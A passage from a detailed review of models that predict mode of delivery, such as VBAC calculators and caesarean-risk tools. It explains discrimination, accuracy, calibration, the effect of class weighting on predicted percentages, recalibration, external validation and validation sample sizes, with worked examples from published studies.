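Later reviews of machine learning include higher AUCs, but these are no more believable than the earlier top figures. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Delivery Modes* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 studies, two of which report an AUC of 0.99. One included 101 women and calculated its AUC on the same data used to train the network. The other used 552 recordings of the baby's heart rate. Zhou and colleagues suspect that both models were overfitted, meaning that they had learned chance patterns in their own data that would not recur in other women. AUCs were lower in the large data sets.

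Review authors can also miss such problems. Abdelgadir Elhabeeb and colleagues rated 11 of their 17 studies at high risk of bias, but they rated a Taiwanese study at low risk in every respect, although its AUC of 0.89 came from 347 records of only 40 women. If records from the same woman were in both the training data and the test data, the model could have scored well by identifying the woman. Many and Many (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, warn of the same mistake with ultrasound images, where frames from one baby are in both sets.

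Later papers can then overstate high figures. Many and Many write that models in a review of 17 studies often achieved AUCs of about 0.90 to 0.93. They probably mean the review by Abdelgadir Elhabeeb and colleagues, in which case the claim is too generous. The review's summary table gives AUCs for ten of the 17 studies, and only the Israeli study exceeds 0.90. Many and Many also compare roughly 0.93 for AI with 0.75 for basic risk scores. The AI figure comes from data collected during labour, while the basic scores use data from before labour, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of using later data.

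Calibration gets far less attention in this literature:

- Of the 63 studies that Hunt and colleagues reviewed, 60 reported discrimination and 20 showed a calibration plot.
- Abdelgadir Elhabeeb and colleagues mention calibration for one study out of 17. They took some of their details from abstracts, so the true number may be higher.
- Many and Many conclude that studies of delivery mode usually give an AUC without calibration. They did not count.

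Hunt and colleagues report that only 36 of the 56 studies that developed a new model published its intercept, the constant at the start of a logistic regression equation (4.810 in Massalha and colleagues' equation). Without the intercept, a reader can still add up a woman's score and rank her against others, but cannot turn the score into a percentage, so nobody outside the original team can check the model's calibration or use it in counselling.

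### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of women whose outcome a model classifies correctly, seems easier to grasp than an AUC. To calculate it, a researcher has to turn each percentage into a yes or a no, usually by treating anything above 50% as a prediction of vaginal birth. Anand's neural network produced these results on the test records:

| | Network predicted VBAC | Network predicted caesarean | Total |
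|---|---|---|---|
| Woman had a VBAC | 55,387 | 39,216 | 94,603 |
| Woman had an unplanned caesarean | 8,499 | 25,504 | 34,003 |

The network predicted the outcome correctly for 55,387 + 25,504 = 80,891 of 128,606 women, an accuracy of 62.9%. A rule that predicts VBAC for everybody would have been correct for 94,603 of them, or 73.6%. This rule cannot distinguish between women, so its AUC is 0.5, yet its accuracy is almost 11 percentage points higher than the network's.

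Anand's logistic regression had a slightly lower AUC than the network, but it correctly classified 97% of the VBACs and 13% of the unplanned caesareans, giving an accuracy of 0.736 × 97% + 0.264 × 13% = 75%. Someone choosing between the two models on accuracy would therefore pick the regression, even though it ranks women slightly less well by their chance of VBAC.

The predicted caesareans would worry a clinician more. The network predicted a caesarean for 64,720 women, but 39,216 of them (61%) had a VBAC. A midwife who passed on these predictions would be telling women that their labour would fail when most of them would give birth vaginally.

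Accuracy can also look high in other studies because one outcome is much more common than the other. *Machine learning prediction models for mode of delivery in prolonged pregnancies* tested several methods on Swedish women who had reached 41 weeks. At the usual cut-off, the logistic regression identified 6% of the caesareans and correctly classified 99% of the other births. Judging by the study's other figures, about a fifth of the women seem to have had a caesarean, so the model's accuracy would be about 80%, roughly the same as if it had predicted no caesareans at all. Givon and colleagues report an accuracy of 95% for their labour model, but how good that is depends on the caesarean rate. If 5% of the women had a caesarean, always predicting vaginal birth would be just as accurate.

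Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of the women flagged by a model have the outcome and how many of those with the outcome the model flags. A useless model scores 0.5 on the ordinary AUC whatever the outcome, but its precision-recall area equals the frequency of the outcome, so it scores high when the outcome is common. In the Swedish study, the logistic regression had a precision-recall area of 0.75 for spontaneous vaginal birth and 0.35 for caesarean, although it was better at ranking women by their risk of caesarean (ordinary AUC 0.69 against 0.65). Anand's XGBoost model has a precision-recall area of 0.879, compared with about 0.736 for a model that guessed.

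More fundamentally, all these measures apply to yes-or-no predictions, which counselling does not require. In the models for Swedish women with one earlier caesarean, most of those who had another caesarean had a predicted chance of VBAC above 60%. Abdelgadir Elhabeeb and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but it would be an error only if the percentages were wrong. If 100 women are correctly given a 65% chance of VBAC, about 35 will still have a caesarean. Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy at any single cut-off because women differ in how much risk they will accept.

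### Four levels of calibration

A model can rank women perfectly and still give every one of them the wrong probability. If a model assigned 9% to each woman who went on to have a VBAC and 8% to each woman who did not, its AUC would be 1, but its percentages would be badly wrong. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving or squaring every prediction does not change it. The early test of the 2007 VBAC calculator showed a milder form of this problem, as the ranking held up but many predictions were too high.

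Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each more demanding than the one before.

**Mean calibration** requires the average prediction to equal the overall rate of the outcome. The usual measure is the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E), where the expected number is the sum of all the predictions. If the predictions for 1,000 women add up to 740 VBACs and 660 occur, O/E is 660/740 = 0.89, and the model overestimates the chance of VBAC on average. Some papers report E/O instead, so readers need to check which ratio is used. Mean calibration is a weak test because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half the women have a prediction of 90% and 80% of them have a VBAC, while the other half have a prediction of 50% and 60% of them do. The average prediction and the overall rate are both 70%, so O/E is 1, even though the predictions are 10 percentage points too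 high for one half and 10 points too low for the other.

**Weak calibration** catches that error. The researcher fits a new logistic regression with the old model's prediction as its only input:

logit(observed probability) = a + b × logit(predicted probability).

Perfect predictions give an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low, which is the typical sign of overfitting. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. In the example, the logits of the predictions are 2.197 (for 90%) and 0 (for 50%), and the logits of what happened are 1.386 and 0.405. The slope is (1.386 − 0.405) / 2.197 = 0.45, and the intercept is 0.405. (Many studies also report an intercept with the slope fixed at 1, which measures the same kind of average error as O/E.)

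**Moderate calibration** means that the observed frequency matches the prediction at every percentage the model produces, which is what most people would mean by "the percentages are right". A calibration curve tests this by plotting the observed frequency against the prediction, with perfect calibration lying on the diagonal. The curve can reveal faults that the intercept and slope miss, such as predictions that are right for most women but far too low for those given the lowest percentages.

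**Strong calibration** requires the prediction to be right for every combination of inputs. Suppose 100 women each have a predicted 58% chance of vaginal birth. Of the 50 with diabetes, 20 give birth vaginally, and of the 50 without it, 38 do. The total is 58, so the model is moderately calibrated at this point, but its prediction is 18 percentage points too high for the women with diabetes and 18 too low for the others. Even six inputs have more combinations than there are women to test them on, so no real study can show strong calibration, and researchers can only check the groups that matter most.

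Calibration is not enough by itself either. A model that gave every woman in Anand's data a 73.6% chance of VBAC would have perfect moderate calibration there, since 73.6% of them had one. But it would tell a woman nothing about her own chance in particular. A counselling tool needs percentages that are accurate and that vary between women.

### Checking calibration properly

Testing a model on the same women whose data were used to fit it proves little. An ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 in that test because of how it is fitted, even if it is badly overfitted.

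*Prediction of Vaginal Delivery in Pregnant Individuals with Class III Obesity* describes a sounder procedure for a model of induced labour. The researchers drew 200 random samples from their data, allowing the same woman to appear more than once, and refitted the model to each. They measured how much better each refitted model did on its own sample than on the original data, and subtracted the average difference from the original model's measured performance. This corrects for overfitting, but it cannot show how the model would do in another hospital. They also reported the calibration intercept, the slope and a smoothed calibration curve.

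Massalha and colleagues repeated the fitting 1,000 times and report a calibration slope of 0.946, so their predictions appear to be only slightly too extreme. They also report a Brier score of 0.141. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a vaginal birth as 1 and a caesarean as 0, so lower is better. It is hard to interpret without a comparison. Because 79.2% of the women gave birth vaginally, predicting 79.2% for every woman would score 0.792 × 0.208 = 0.165, and the model's score is about 14% lower. The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration, so it cannot replace a calibration curve.

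Massalha and colleagues also rely on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, as do Liu and colleagues for their Chinese VBAC model. The test groups women by predicted risk and assesses whether chance could explain the differences between predicted and observed numbers. Both teams took a non-significant result (p = 0.367 and p = 0.205) as a sign of adequate or good calibration. This is weak evidence, because the test will often miss serious errors in a small study and will flag trivial ones in a very large study, and the p-value doesn't show how big the errors are or which women they affect. The class III obesity study omitted the test because of its known limitations.

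Sample size also limits how precisely the calibration curve can be estimated. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) repeats a recommendation of at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise assessment. Massalha and colleagues had 99 women with a caesarean. Data are scarcest at the ends of the range of predictions. Few women with a predicted chance of 25% attempt labour, so the curve is least certain for the women whom the prediction might influence most.

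The calibration of neural networks should be checked with particular care. Alkan and colleagues describe research in which deeper and more complex networks classified images more accurately but had worse calibration, for reasons that nobody fully understands. The usual measure in that field is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts predictions into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result depends on the number of bins, and opposite errors within a bin still cancel. It is unclear how far the findings on image networks apply to birth records. One of the poorly calibrated networks had 110 layers, while Anand's has three hidden layers and a penalty on large weights, which tends to improve calibration.

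Anand reports no calibration check for any of the three models. There is a specific reason to expect the neural network's percentages to be wrong.

### How class weighting changes the percentages

Machine-learning courses often teach students to correct for one outcome being more common than another. When 73.6% of labours end in VBAC, a model with a 50% cut-off will label few women as likely to have a caesarean. Anand was unhappy that the logistic regression identified only 13% of caesareans, so for the neural network Anand used class weights, which make errors about women who had a caesarean count for more during training than errors about women who had a VBAC.

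The effect on the percentages follows from a short calculation. Take a large group of women with identical recorded facts, of whom a share p have a VBAC. The network must give all of them the same prediction, q. Training looks for the q that makes the weighted loss as small as possible:

loss = −[w₁ × p × ln(q) + w₀ × (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)],

where w₁ is the weight for a VBAC and w₀ the weight for a caesarean. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

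q / (1 − q) = (w₁ / w₀) × p / (1 − p).

Ordinary training uses equal weights, so q equals p and the network is trained towards the true probability. If the weights are unequal, it is trained towards odds that are wrong by a factor of w₁ / w₀.

The common choice is "balanced" weights, which make the two outcomes count equally in total. Each weight is 1 divided by twice the outcome's share of the records:

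- w₁ = 1 / (2 × 0.736) = 0.68
- w₀ = 1 / (2 × 0.264) = 1.89

The ratio is 0.264 / 0.736 = 0.359, so the network's odds of VBAC are 36% of the true odds. A woman whose true chance is 75% has odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying by 0.359 gives odds of 1.08 to 1, so the screen would show her about 52%.

| True chance of VBAC | Chance shown with balanced weights |
|---|---|
| 50% | 26% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 75% | 52% |
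| 85% | 67% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 95% | 87% |

Anand names the software function that computed the weights but does not state that the setting was "balanced", though the results suggest that it was. Under balanced weights, a displayed chance of 50% corresponds to a true chance of 73.6%, the average for the whole group. A 50% cut-off would then separate women above the average from those below it, and the network did predict a caesarean for almost exactly half of them (64,720 of 128,606). The unweighted logistic regression predicted one for about 6%.

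The errors are large enough to change what women choose. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that women with at least a 60–70% chance of VBAC do no worse with labour than with planned surgery. The uncorrected network would show a woman a 70% chance only if her true chance were about 87%. Many good candidates for labour would therefore see a discouragingly low estimate, and readers could not detect the problem from the AUC of 0.7287.

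Balanced weights inflate predicted risks more when the outcome is rarer. According to the RCOG, about 0.5% of trials of labour end in uterine rupture. Training a rupture model with balanced weights would multiply the predicted odds by 0.995 / 0.005 = 199, so a woman with a true risk of 1% would see a predicted risk of 67%.

Other methods change the data instead of the weights. Researchers may remove some records of women with the common outcome, duplicate records of women with the rare one, or generate similar artificial ones. All these methods shift the predicted odds in much the same direction as weighting does. One study in the review by Zhou and colleagues used artificial records and reached an accuracy of 98.34% on the balanced data set. That figure would not apply in a clinic, where the outcomes are not balanced.

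In the best-known study of the damage, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues compared logistic regressions with and without three such corrections, using simulated data and real data on ovarian tumours. The corrected models greatly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome, and their AUCs were no higher. The corrections gave a better balance between false positives and false negatives, but changing the uncorrected model's cut-off had much the same effect.

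That finding casts doubt on Anand's explanation that the low recognition of caesareans is a limitation of linear models. The network recognised 75% of caesareans and the logistic regression 13%, but the network's effective cut-off was a true chance of 73.6%, while the logistic regression's was 50%. Their AUCs differ by only 0.02, so raising the logistic regression's cut-off to 73.6% would probably have closed most of the gap in recognition.

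Weighting can be reasonable when a tool's output is an alarm and a missed case is worse than a false alarm. Even then, a developer can get the same alarm by applying a lower cut-off to calibrated probabilities, and can also show those probabilities to users. Weighting has little benefit for counselling unless the developer reverses it afterwards.

### Recalibration

The effect of the weights is easy to reverse if they are the only problem. Multiplying the displayed odds by 0.736 / 0.264 = 2.79 turns 52% back into 75%. This is equivalent to adding ln(2.79) = 1.03 to every prediction on the logit scale.

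More generally, a researcher who has a group of women with known outcomes can estimate the correction from them:

logit(new prediction) = a + b × logit(old prediction).

This equation, which measures weak calibration, can also correct the predictions. If only the average is wrong, the researcher fixes b at 1 and estimates a, which moves every prediction up or down. If the predictions are also too extreme or not extreme enough, the researcher estimates both a and b. In the example with a slope of 0.45 and an intercept of 0.405, the equation turns 90% into 80% and 50% into 60%, as it should. A woman whose original prediction was 75% would now be given 71%, since 0.405 + 0.447 × 1.099 = 0.896 on the logit scale.

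Recalibration needs much less data than building a model because it estimates one or two numbers instead of dozens. As long as b is positive, it keeps the women in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged and cannot fix a model that ranks them badly. It also applies the same correction to everybody with the same prediction, so if a model's predictions are too low for women with diabetes and too high for the rest, both errors will remain. Researchers need to check the result on women whose data were not used to estimate a and b, or the new calibration curve will look better than it is.

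Developers seldom do this upkeep. Hunt and colleagues found that the best emergency caesarean models had not been recalibrated since they were developed, and about four in five of the studies they reviewed used data from before 2018. Caesarean rates have changed since then, and a model can still rank women correctly by risk after its percentages have become inaccurate. Replacing a model can also improve the percentages without improving the ranking. In *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean*, Syed, McFadden and colleagues (2026) compared the 2007 and 2021 VBAC calculators at an American community hospital. The two predicted who would have a VBAC about equally well, but the 2021 version's percentages were closer to the hospital's observed rates.

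## External validation in other hospitals, countries and years

External validation tests a finished model on women from a place, period or setting that its developers did not use, by comparing its predictions with what happened. Syed and colleagues did this to compare the two VBAC calculators at a community hospital. They applied both published equations, unchanged, to the records of women eligible for a trial of labour there between September 2019 and August 2022.

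Tests in other hospitals, countries or years are uncommon. Hunt and colleagues thought eight emergency caesarean models worth considering for clinical use, and only those eight combined a low risk of bias with a test on an independent data set. Papers also call a model "validated" after several kinds of test, some of which involve neither a new hospital nor a new year.

### From a random split to a different kind of hospital

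A random split is the weakest of these tests. Anand and Yang each fitted models to about four-fifths of their birth records and tested them on the rest. The women in both sets gave birth in the same hospitals and years, and the same staff filled in their forms. The test can therefore reveal overfitting but little else. If those hospitals operate more readily than others, the predictions will still look accurate in this test.

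Cross-validation makes better use of a small data set. The researcher divides the records into parts, often ten, fits the model to all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Bootstrap resampling has the same purpose. In *Prediction of Vaginal Delivery in Pregnant Individuals with Class III Obesity*, it lowered the AUC from 0.784 to 0.746 and the calibration slope from 1 to 0.74. Overfitting was likely because the model had eight predictors and data from only 183 women, when the researchers calculated that they needed about 262. They shrank every coefficient by multiplying it by 0.74, but they still want external validation before anyone uses the model in counselling.

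Temporal validation tests a model on later births from the same source, so it can show whether the model still works after patients and practice have changed, but not whether it works elsewhere. Yang used both this test and a random split. The best AUC for all births was 0.840 with the random split and 0.839 in later years, and for low-risk women it was 0.741 and 0.743, so the models evidently ranked women by risk about equally well in later years. Part of the reason is that Yang's outcome includes planned repeat caesareans, and the two strongest predictors, an earlier caesarean and a breech baby, led to surgery about as reliably at the end of the decade as at the start. Yang reports AUC and classification measures but not calibration. The national caesarean rate only fell from 32.4% in 2013 to 31.5% in 2022, so the average prediction was probably close to the actual rate. However, differences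 between counties grew over the same period, and a model that is accurate on average nationally can still be wrong in many of the places where women give birth.

Papers use the term "external validation" inconsistently. *Risk calculator to predict cesarean delivery among women* describes a tool also known as the Rossi calculator, after its lead developer. Its developers built the model on US births from 2012 to 2016, checked it by cross-validation, and then tested it on a separate set of births, which they called "external validation". Hu and colleagues call this temporal validation because the births came from the same national records a year later. The AUC fell from 0.787 to 0.780.

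Geographic validation moves the model to another region. Hu and colleagues did both kinds of test with their model of caesarean after induction, which they built on births in New South Wales and Queensland from 2016 to 2019:

| Test | Women | Caesarean rate | AUC (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, January to July 2020 | 14,527 | 22.5% | 0.757 (0.747–0.765) |
| Victoria, 2016 to 2018 | 14,755 | 19.0% | 0.747 (0.738–0.755) |

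Reported calibration was also good in the later New South Wales births. The Victorian test is harder to interpret because its data contained only women without medical conditions or pregnancy complications. It shows that the model can rank healthy women in a third state, but it did not test the model on Victorian women with diabetes or pre-eclampsia. Nobody can tell whether the small drop in AUC came from the change of state or the change of patients.

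The most demanding test is to apply a model in a different kind of care, such as using a model developed in American research hospitals at teaching hospitals in Ethiopia. A model that still predicts well there probably reflects something general about labour. If it predicts poorly, the result alone doesn't show which of the many differences between the settings was responsible.

### The VBAC calculator in Ethiopia

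*Validation of a Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery Prediction Model* tested the 2007 calculator on 268 women who attempted labour at three hospitals in Addis Ababa in 2015 and early 2016. The AUC was 0.75 (95% CI 0.69–0.81), the same as in the original American data, and the researchers concluded that the calculator could be used in counselling. Their own figures for calibration point the other way:

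| Predicted chance of VBAC | Women | VBACs expected | VBACs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 60–70% | 25 | 16 | 13 |
| 70–80% | 72 | 54 | 36 |
| 80–90% | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| 90–100% | 86 | 82 | 82 |

The expected numbers use the midpoint of each ten-point band as the prediction. They add up to about 220 VBACs, but only 186 occurred, an O/E of 0.85. The highest predictions were accurate, but the 144 women with predictions between 70% and 90%, more than half of the total, had a VBAC rate of 60%, about 20 percentage points lower than predicted.

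The researchers claimed good calibration because a Hosmer–Lemeshow test was non-significant (p = 0.262). The table appears to contradict that result. Applying the same test to these five bands gives a statistic of about 40, and anything above 11 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The most likely explanation is that the software fitted a new regression to the Ethiopian data and tested that instead, which would not show whether the calculator's own percentages were accurate.

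The article also misreports the classification results. It gives a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 90.2% at a cut-off of 80%. Recalculating from the bands shows that these figures belong to the 60% cut-off, and that 90.2% is the share of unplanned caesareans that the calculator wrongly classed as VBACs. At 80%, the sensitivity is 71% and the specificity is 68%.

The predictions were too high partly because the researchers left out race, reasoning that it varies little in Ethiopia. The 2007 equation lowers the estimate for Black women, so without race every woman received the higher figure. Differences in care may also have contributed. Staff usually monitored the baby by listening at intervals with a Pinard stethoscope, a simple horn, and the researchers describe bottlenecks in emergency obstetric care in Ethiopia. Selection probably doesn't explain the gap, because the hospitals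 offered labour only to women with an adequate pelvis and a baby estimated at under 4 kg, which ought to have raised the success rate.

The Ethiopian article also lists AUCs for the calculator of 0.72 in Canada, 0.71 in Australia and 0.81 in Japan. The VBAC rate was 83% in the Australian study and 91.5% in the Japanese study, compared with 69% in Addis Ababa. Because these rates differ so much, similar AUCs are no reason to expect the calculator's predicted probabilities to be accurate in all these countries.

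Even within the United States, one version of a tool can give accurate percentages while another does not. *Validation of the MFMU Network VBAC Calculators at an Academic Institution* found the first-visit calculator accurate at one hospital. The network's admission calculator was less accurate, although it uses more information about each woman. Among women with high predictions, it forecast a success rate of 96%, but 78% had a VBAC. Among those with low predictions, it forecast 44% and the observed rate was 26%, a gap that chance could explain. The admission calculator may have done worse because findings at admission depend more on local habits, such as how early in labour a hospital admits women and how its staff judge the cervix.

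The current VBAC calculator also relies on old data. The MFMU Network updated the web page in November 2023, but the women in the dataset gave birth between 1999 and 2002. Figures cited by Liu and colleagues put the share of American women attempting labour after a caesarean at 30.2% in 1996, 11.3% in 2003 and 21.7% in 2020. The network's data therefore come from years when attempts were falling rapidly, and the women who still attempted labour may have differed from those who do so now. The age of the data doesn't prove that the calculator's percentages are wrong. The revised version's predictions were reasonably close in the hospital that Syed and colleagues studied, but one hospital is weak evidence for a tool used nationally.

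### Why the percentages change from place to place

The **baseline caesarean rate** is the easiest cause to see, because anyone can guess beforehand which way it will push predictions. Ahmed, Donga and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of web-based calculator to predict cesarean delivery after induction*, followed 577 induced women for a year at a referral hospital in India, where 40.2% had a caesarean. *Validation of models that predict cesarean section* tested the older Peregrine and Rane models on 240 Dutch women, of whom 11% had a caesarean.

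| Model | Tested in | AUC | Predicted risk of caesarean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction calculator (Pennsylvania) | India | 0.785 | Low risks slightly too high, high risks too low |
| Rossi calculator | India | 0.772 | Too low at every threshold above 11% |
| Peregrine | Netherlands | 0.76 | Too high |
| Rane | Netherlands | 0.67 | Too high, with worse calibration than Peregrine |

The Rossi calculator ranked the Indian women by risk nearly as well as American ones, but its percentages came from a population in which 19.2% of inductions ended in a caesarean. The odds of a caesarean in the Indian hospital were 2.8 times as high (0.673 against 0.238). If that ratio applied equally to everyone, a woman shown a 20% risk would have had a 41% risk. Some of the difference must come from the women themselves, so the correction for a given woman would probably be smaller.

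Predicted percentages sometimes remain accurate in new groups of women. A published calculator had an AUC of 0.77 and good calibration in another group of 548 women whose labour was induced, 29% of whom had a caesarean.

A different **mix of patients** affects discrimination more predictably than calibration. Of the women in Addis Ababa, 41% had given birth vaginally before, compared with 8% of the 720 women whom Liu and colleagues studied in Shanghai. A model that relies on earlier vaginal births would tend to have a lower AUC in Shanghai because so few women there had one. Its predicted probabilities could still be accurate, because changing the number of women of each type doesn't affect calibration if the prediction is correct for each type. They can become inaccurate when women with the same recorded facts differ between hospitals in something the model leaves out, such as the size of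 their babies or the reason for the first caesarean.

**Labour practice** can change the outcome for identical women. In the Canadian study of class III obesity, the hospital had no standard definition of a failed induction, and the obstetrician in charge decided when to stop. Of the 79 caesareans with a recorded cervical measurement, 61 took place before the cervix had opened to 6 cm, the start of active labour under American guidance. The model's estimates of the chance of vaginal birth would presumably be too low at a hospital that usually waited longer.

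Practice also changes within a hospital or region. *Does induction of labor without a medical indication explain the overall increase* compared inductions before and after ARRIVE, a large American trial of induction at 39 weeks published in 2018. The caesarean rate among induced women fell from 27.8% in 2014–17 to 24.2% in 2018–21. It fell from 30.1% to 23.0% among women induced before 41 weeks because of their own illness, but hardly changed (28.0% to 27.3%) among those induced at 41 weeks or later with unbroken waters. A model fitted to the earlier births would now overestimate the risk for the women induced because of illness, but be about right for those induced at 41 weeks or later.

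The Shanghai data show how such a change can make a model's predictions less accurate while barely changing its AUC. Liu and colleagues built their VBAC model on 481 women from 2016 to May 2020 and tested it on 239 from the following two and a half years. Between the two periods, the share of women who received oxytocin, a drug that starts or strengthens contractions, rose from 21% to 38%, and the share whose labour began by itself fell from 82% to 65%. The model uses both oxytocin use and spontaneous labour as inputs, and both changes lower the predicted chance of VBAC.

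The VBAC rate, however, stayed at about 81%. The published tables imply that the share of women with a prediction below 70% rose from 17% to 30%, and that their VBAC rate rose from 49% to 63%. Oxytocin was presumably a sign of a difficult labour in the earlier period and had become more routine by the later one. The numbers are small, so chance and overfitting may explain part of the shift. But Liu and colleagues propose 70% as the level at which women should consider labour, and 45 of the 72 women below it in the later period gave birth vaginally. The AUC fell from 0.780 to 0.774.

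How staff **record the variables** also matters. In Addis Ababa, some women had to recall their weight before pregnancy or the reason for a caesarean at another centre. People often under-report their weight, and the effect on predictions depends on the model. Massalha and colleagues' equation for pregnancies with poor foetal growth subtracts 0.073 from a woman's score for each unit of BMI, so entering a BMI two units too low would raise a 58% chance of vaginal birth to 62%. This error is small for one woman, but it would shift estimates across the whole clinic in the same direction. The same mistake would barely change the class III obesity model's estimates, because its coefficient for BMI is so small.

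Missing values can also make a tool less reliable in a new clinic. Hu and colleagues coded unknown numbers as 99, and their public web application, *Predicting Caesarean Section Following Induction of Labour*, tells users to do the same. Fewer than 3% of values were missing in the data used to build the model. A decision tree treats 99 as a very large number unless it has learned a separate rule for it, so it could handle a woman with an unknown BMI like a woman with an extremely high one. The accuracy of such predictions is unknown in clinics that leave BMI blank more often or for different reasons.

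### How many women a validation needs

A small validation can make a bad model look acceptable, or a good one look poor. For O/E, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, a short formula gives the precision:

SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − p) / (np)).

Here n is the number of women, p is the proportion who have the outcome, and SE is the standard error. The observed number of outcomes has a binomial variance of np(1 − p). Dividing this by the square of the expected number, (np)², gives the approximate variance of the logarithm of the ratio. The formula treats the sum of the predictions as fixed.

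With p = 0.74, close to the VBAC rate in American data, and n = 560, the standard error is √(0.26 / 414.4) = 0.025. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so 560 women are enough to estimate O/E to within about 5%, or 3.7 percentage points for an average prediction of 74%. The Ethiopian validation had a margin of about 8%, so the interval around its O/E of 0.85 is roughly 0.78 to 0.92. This interval lies below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the excessive predictions.

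Because the margin is a percentage of the outcome rate, it depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Data from the same 560 women would estimate the O/E for unplanned caesarean (p = 0.26) only to within about 15%, but 15% of 26% is about 3.9 percentage points, so the margin is almost unchanged in absolute terms. The uncertainty is substantial when the outcome is rare. The Dutch study had 27 caesareans, and its O/E could be off by 30% in one direction or 43% in the other.

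An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it. If 74% of women have a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC), this requires 385 women. The margin of error for the ratio of observed to expected births (O/E) is then about 6%, not much worse than with 560 women. A sample of 385 is less adequate for estimating the rest of the calibration curve. If 40 of the women had predictions near 50%, the observed VBAC rate among them would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way, and these women may face the hardest choice.

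Current guidance, much of it by the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues, replaces the fixed number with a calculation. The researcher chooses how precisely to estimate O/E, the calibration slope and the AUC, works out the sample size needed for each, and uses the largest. Liu and colleagues, who had 239 women, followed a similar method and calculated that they needed 145 for the AUC, 182 for the calibration intercept and 236 for the slope.

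The required sample size depends on how precise the slope estimate needs to be. With the target standard error of 0.2, a perfectly calibrated model could produce an estimate from about 0.6 to 1.4. If the true slope were 0.6 and the intercept 0, women told they had a 90% chance would actually have a 79% chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many women, or about 940. By this standard, most of the validations described here are too small to confirm good calibration, although several are large enough to reveal poor calibration.

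### Can a model ever count as validated?

Some statisticians object to calling any prediction model "validated". They argue that a model's calibration is specific to a population and a time. The Rossi calculator, for example, did well on American births in 2017 but gave Indian women risks that were too low. Another hospital cannot know in advance which of these populations its patients resemble. Further studies would not settle the matter permanently, because practice keeps changing. On this view, researchers should measure how much performance varies between places and years, and a hospital should treat a good result from elsewhere as a reason to run its own test.

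A hospital doesn't need a model that works everywhere, because it can check the predictions against its own recent births, recalibrate them if they are off, and repeat this every few years. In new settings, a model's ranking of women by risk has usually held up better than its predicted percentages, so adjusting one or two numbers may correct most of the error. The Indian hospital, with 232 caesareans and 345 vaginal births, already has enough data to adjust the Rossi calculator's average prediction.

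This reply seems right for large maternity services, but it is harder to apply where labour after caesarean is rare. The hospital in Shanghai delivers about 12,000 babies a year but had only 720 eligible trials of labour in seven years. At that rate it would need more than five years to collect 560, and its use of oxytocin changed substantially in less time than that. The three hospitals in Addis Ababa had 282 trials in ten months, so together they could collect 560 in under two years. Smaller units would have to pool their records with neighbours whose practice is similar, and would need to check that it is.

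Recalibration also cannot fully account for the uneven fall in caesareans after the ARRIVE trial, because it gives women with the same original prediction the same new one. Lowering every predicted risk by the average amount would leave the estimates too high for women induced because of illness and make them too low for women induced at 41 weeks.

Hu and colleagues have made local checking easier than most developers do by publishing their code, data dictionary and trained model. They caution that the results may not apply in countries with different health systems, and they want impact studies, ideally randomised trials, before any clinical adoption. Their calculator is nevertheless open to anyone. It has a field for an Australian postcode, but users can enter 9999 for "unknown". A midwife in Manchester could therefore get a percentage from it today, although there is no evidence that it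 is accurate for women there.

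## Calibration in subgroups and the use of race as a predictor

Recalibrating a model on a hospital's own births corrects its average prediction, but the predictions can still be too high for some kinds of women and too low for others. A model is calibrated within a group if, for every probability p that it produces,

P(VBAC | the prediction is p and the woman belongs to the group) = p.

Moderate calibration requires this only for all women taken together.

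Suppose 1,000 women attempt labour and a calculator gives each of them a 75% chance of VBAC. In group A, 624 of 800 women (78%) have a VBAC, and in group B, 126 of 200 (63%) do. The total is 750, so the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E) is 1 overall, but it is 1.04 in group A and 0.84 in group B. The prediction is three percentage points too low for group A and 12 points too high for group B. When the overall average is right, the errors must cancel (800 × 3 = 200 × 12), so the smaller group always has the larger error.

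If a logistic regression model has a yes-or-no term for a group, its predicted probabilities for that group add up to the observed number of outcomes in the data used to fit the model. This is because the standard fitting procedure makes the sum of (outcome − prediction) × x equal zero for each predictor x. If x is 1 for women in the group and 0 for everyone else, the errors within the group must sum to zero. A model with a term for earlier vaginal birth is therefore right on average for women who have had one, at least in the hospitals that supplied the data.

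Groups without a term and combinations of groups have no such guarantee. For example, the equation that Massalha and colleagues published subtracts the same 0.073 per unit of BMI whether or not the woman has given birth before. If a higher BMI lowers the chance of vaginal birth more in a first labour, the equation will overestimate that chance for heavier first-time mothers and underestimate it for lighter ones, while still being right on average for first-time mothers.

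### BMI, earlier births and earlier caesareans

Maykin, Mularz and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of a Prediction Model for Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery*, tested the 2007 VBAC calculator on 568 women at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA):

| Predicted chance of VBAC | Women | Average prediction | Observed VBAC rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 30 | 29% | 57% |
| 35–65% | 229 | 52% | 61% |
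| Above 65% | 309 | 79% | 79% |

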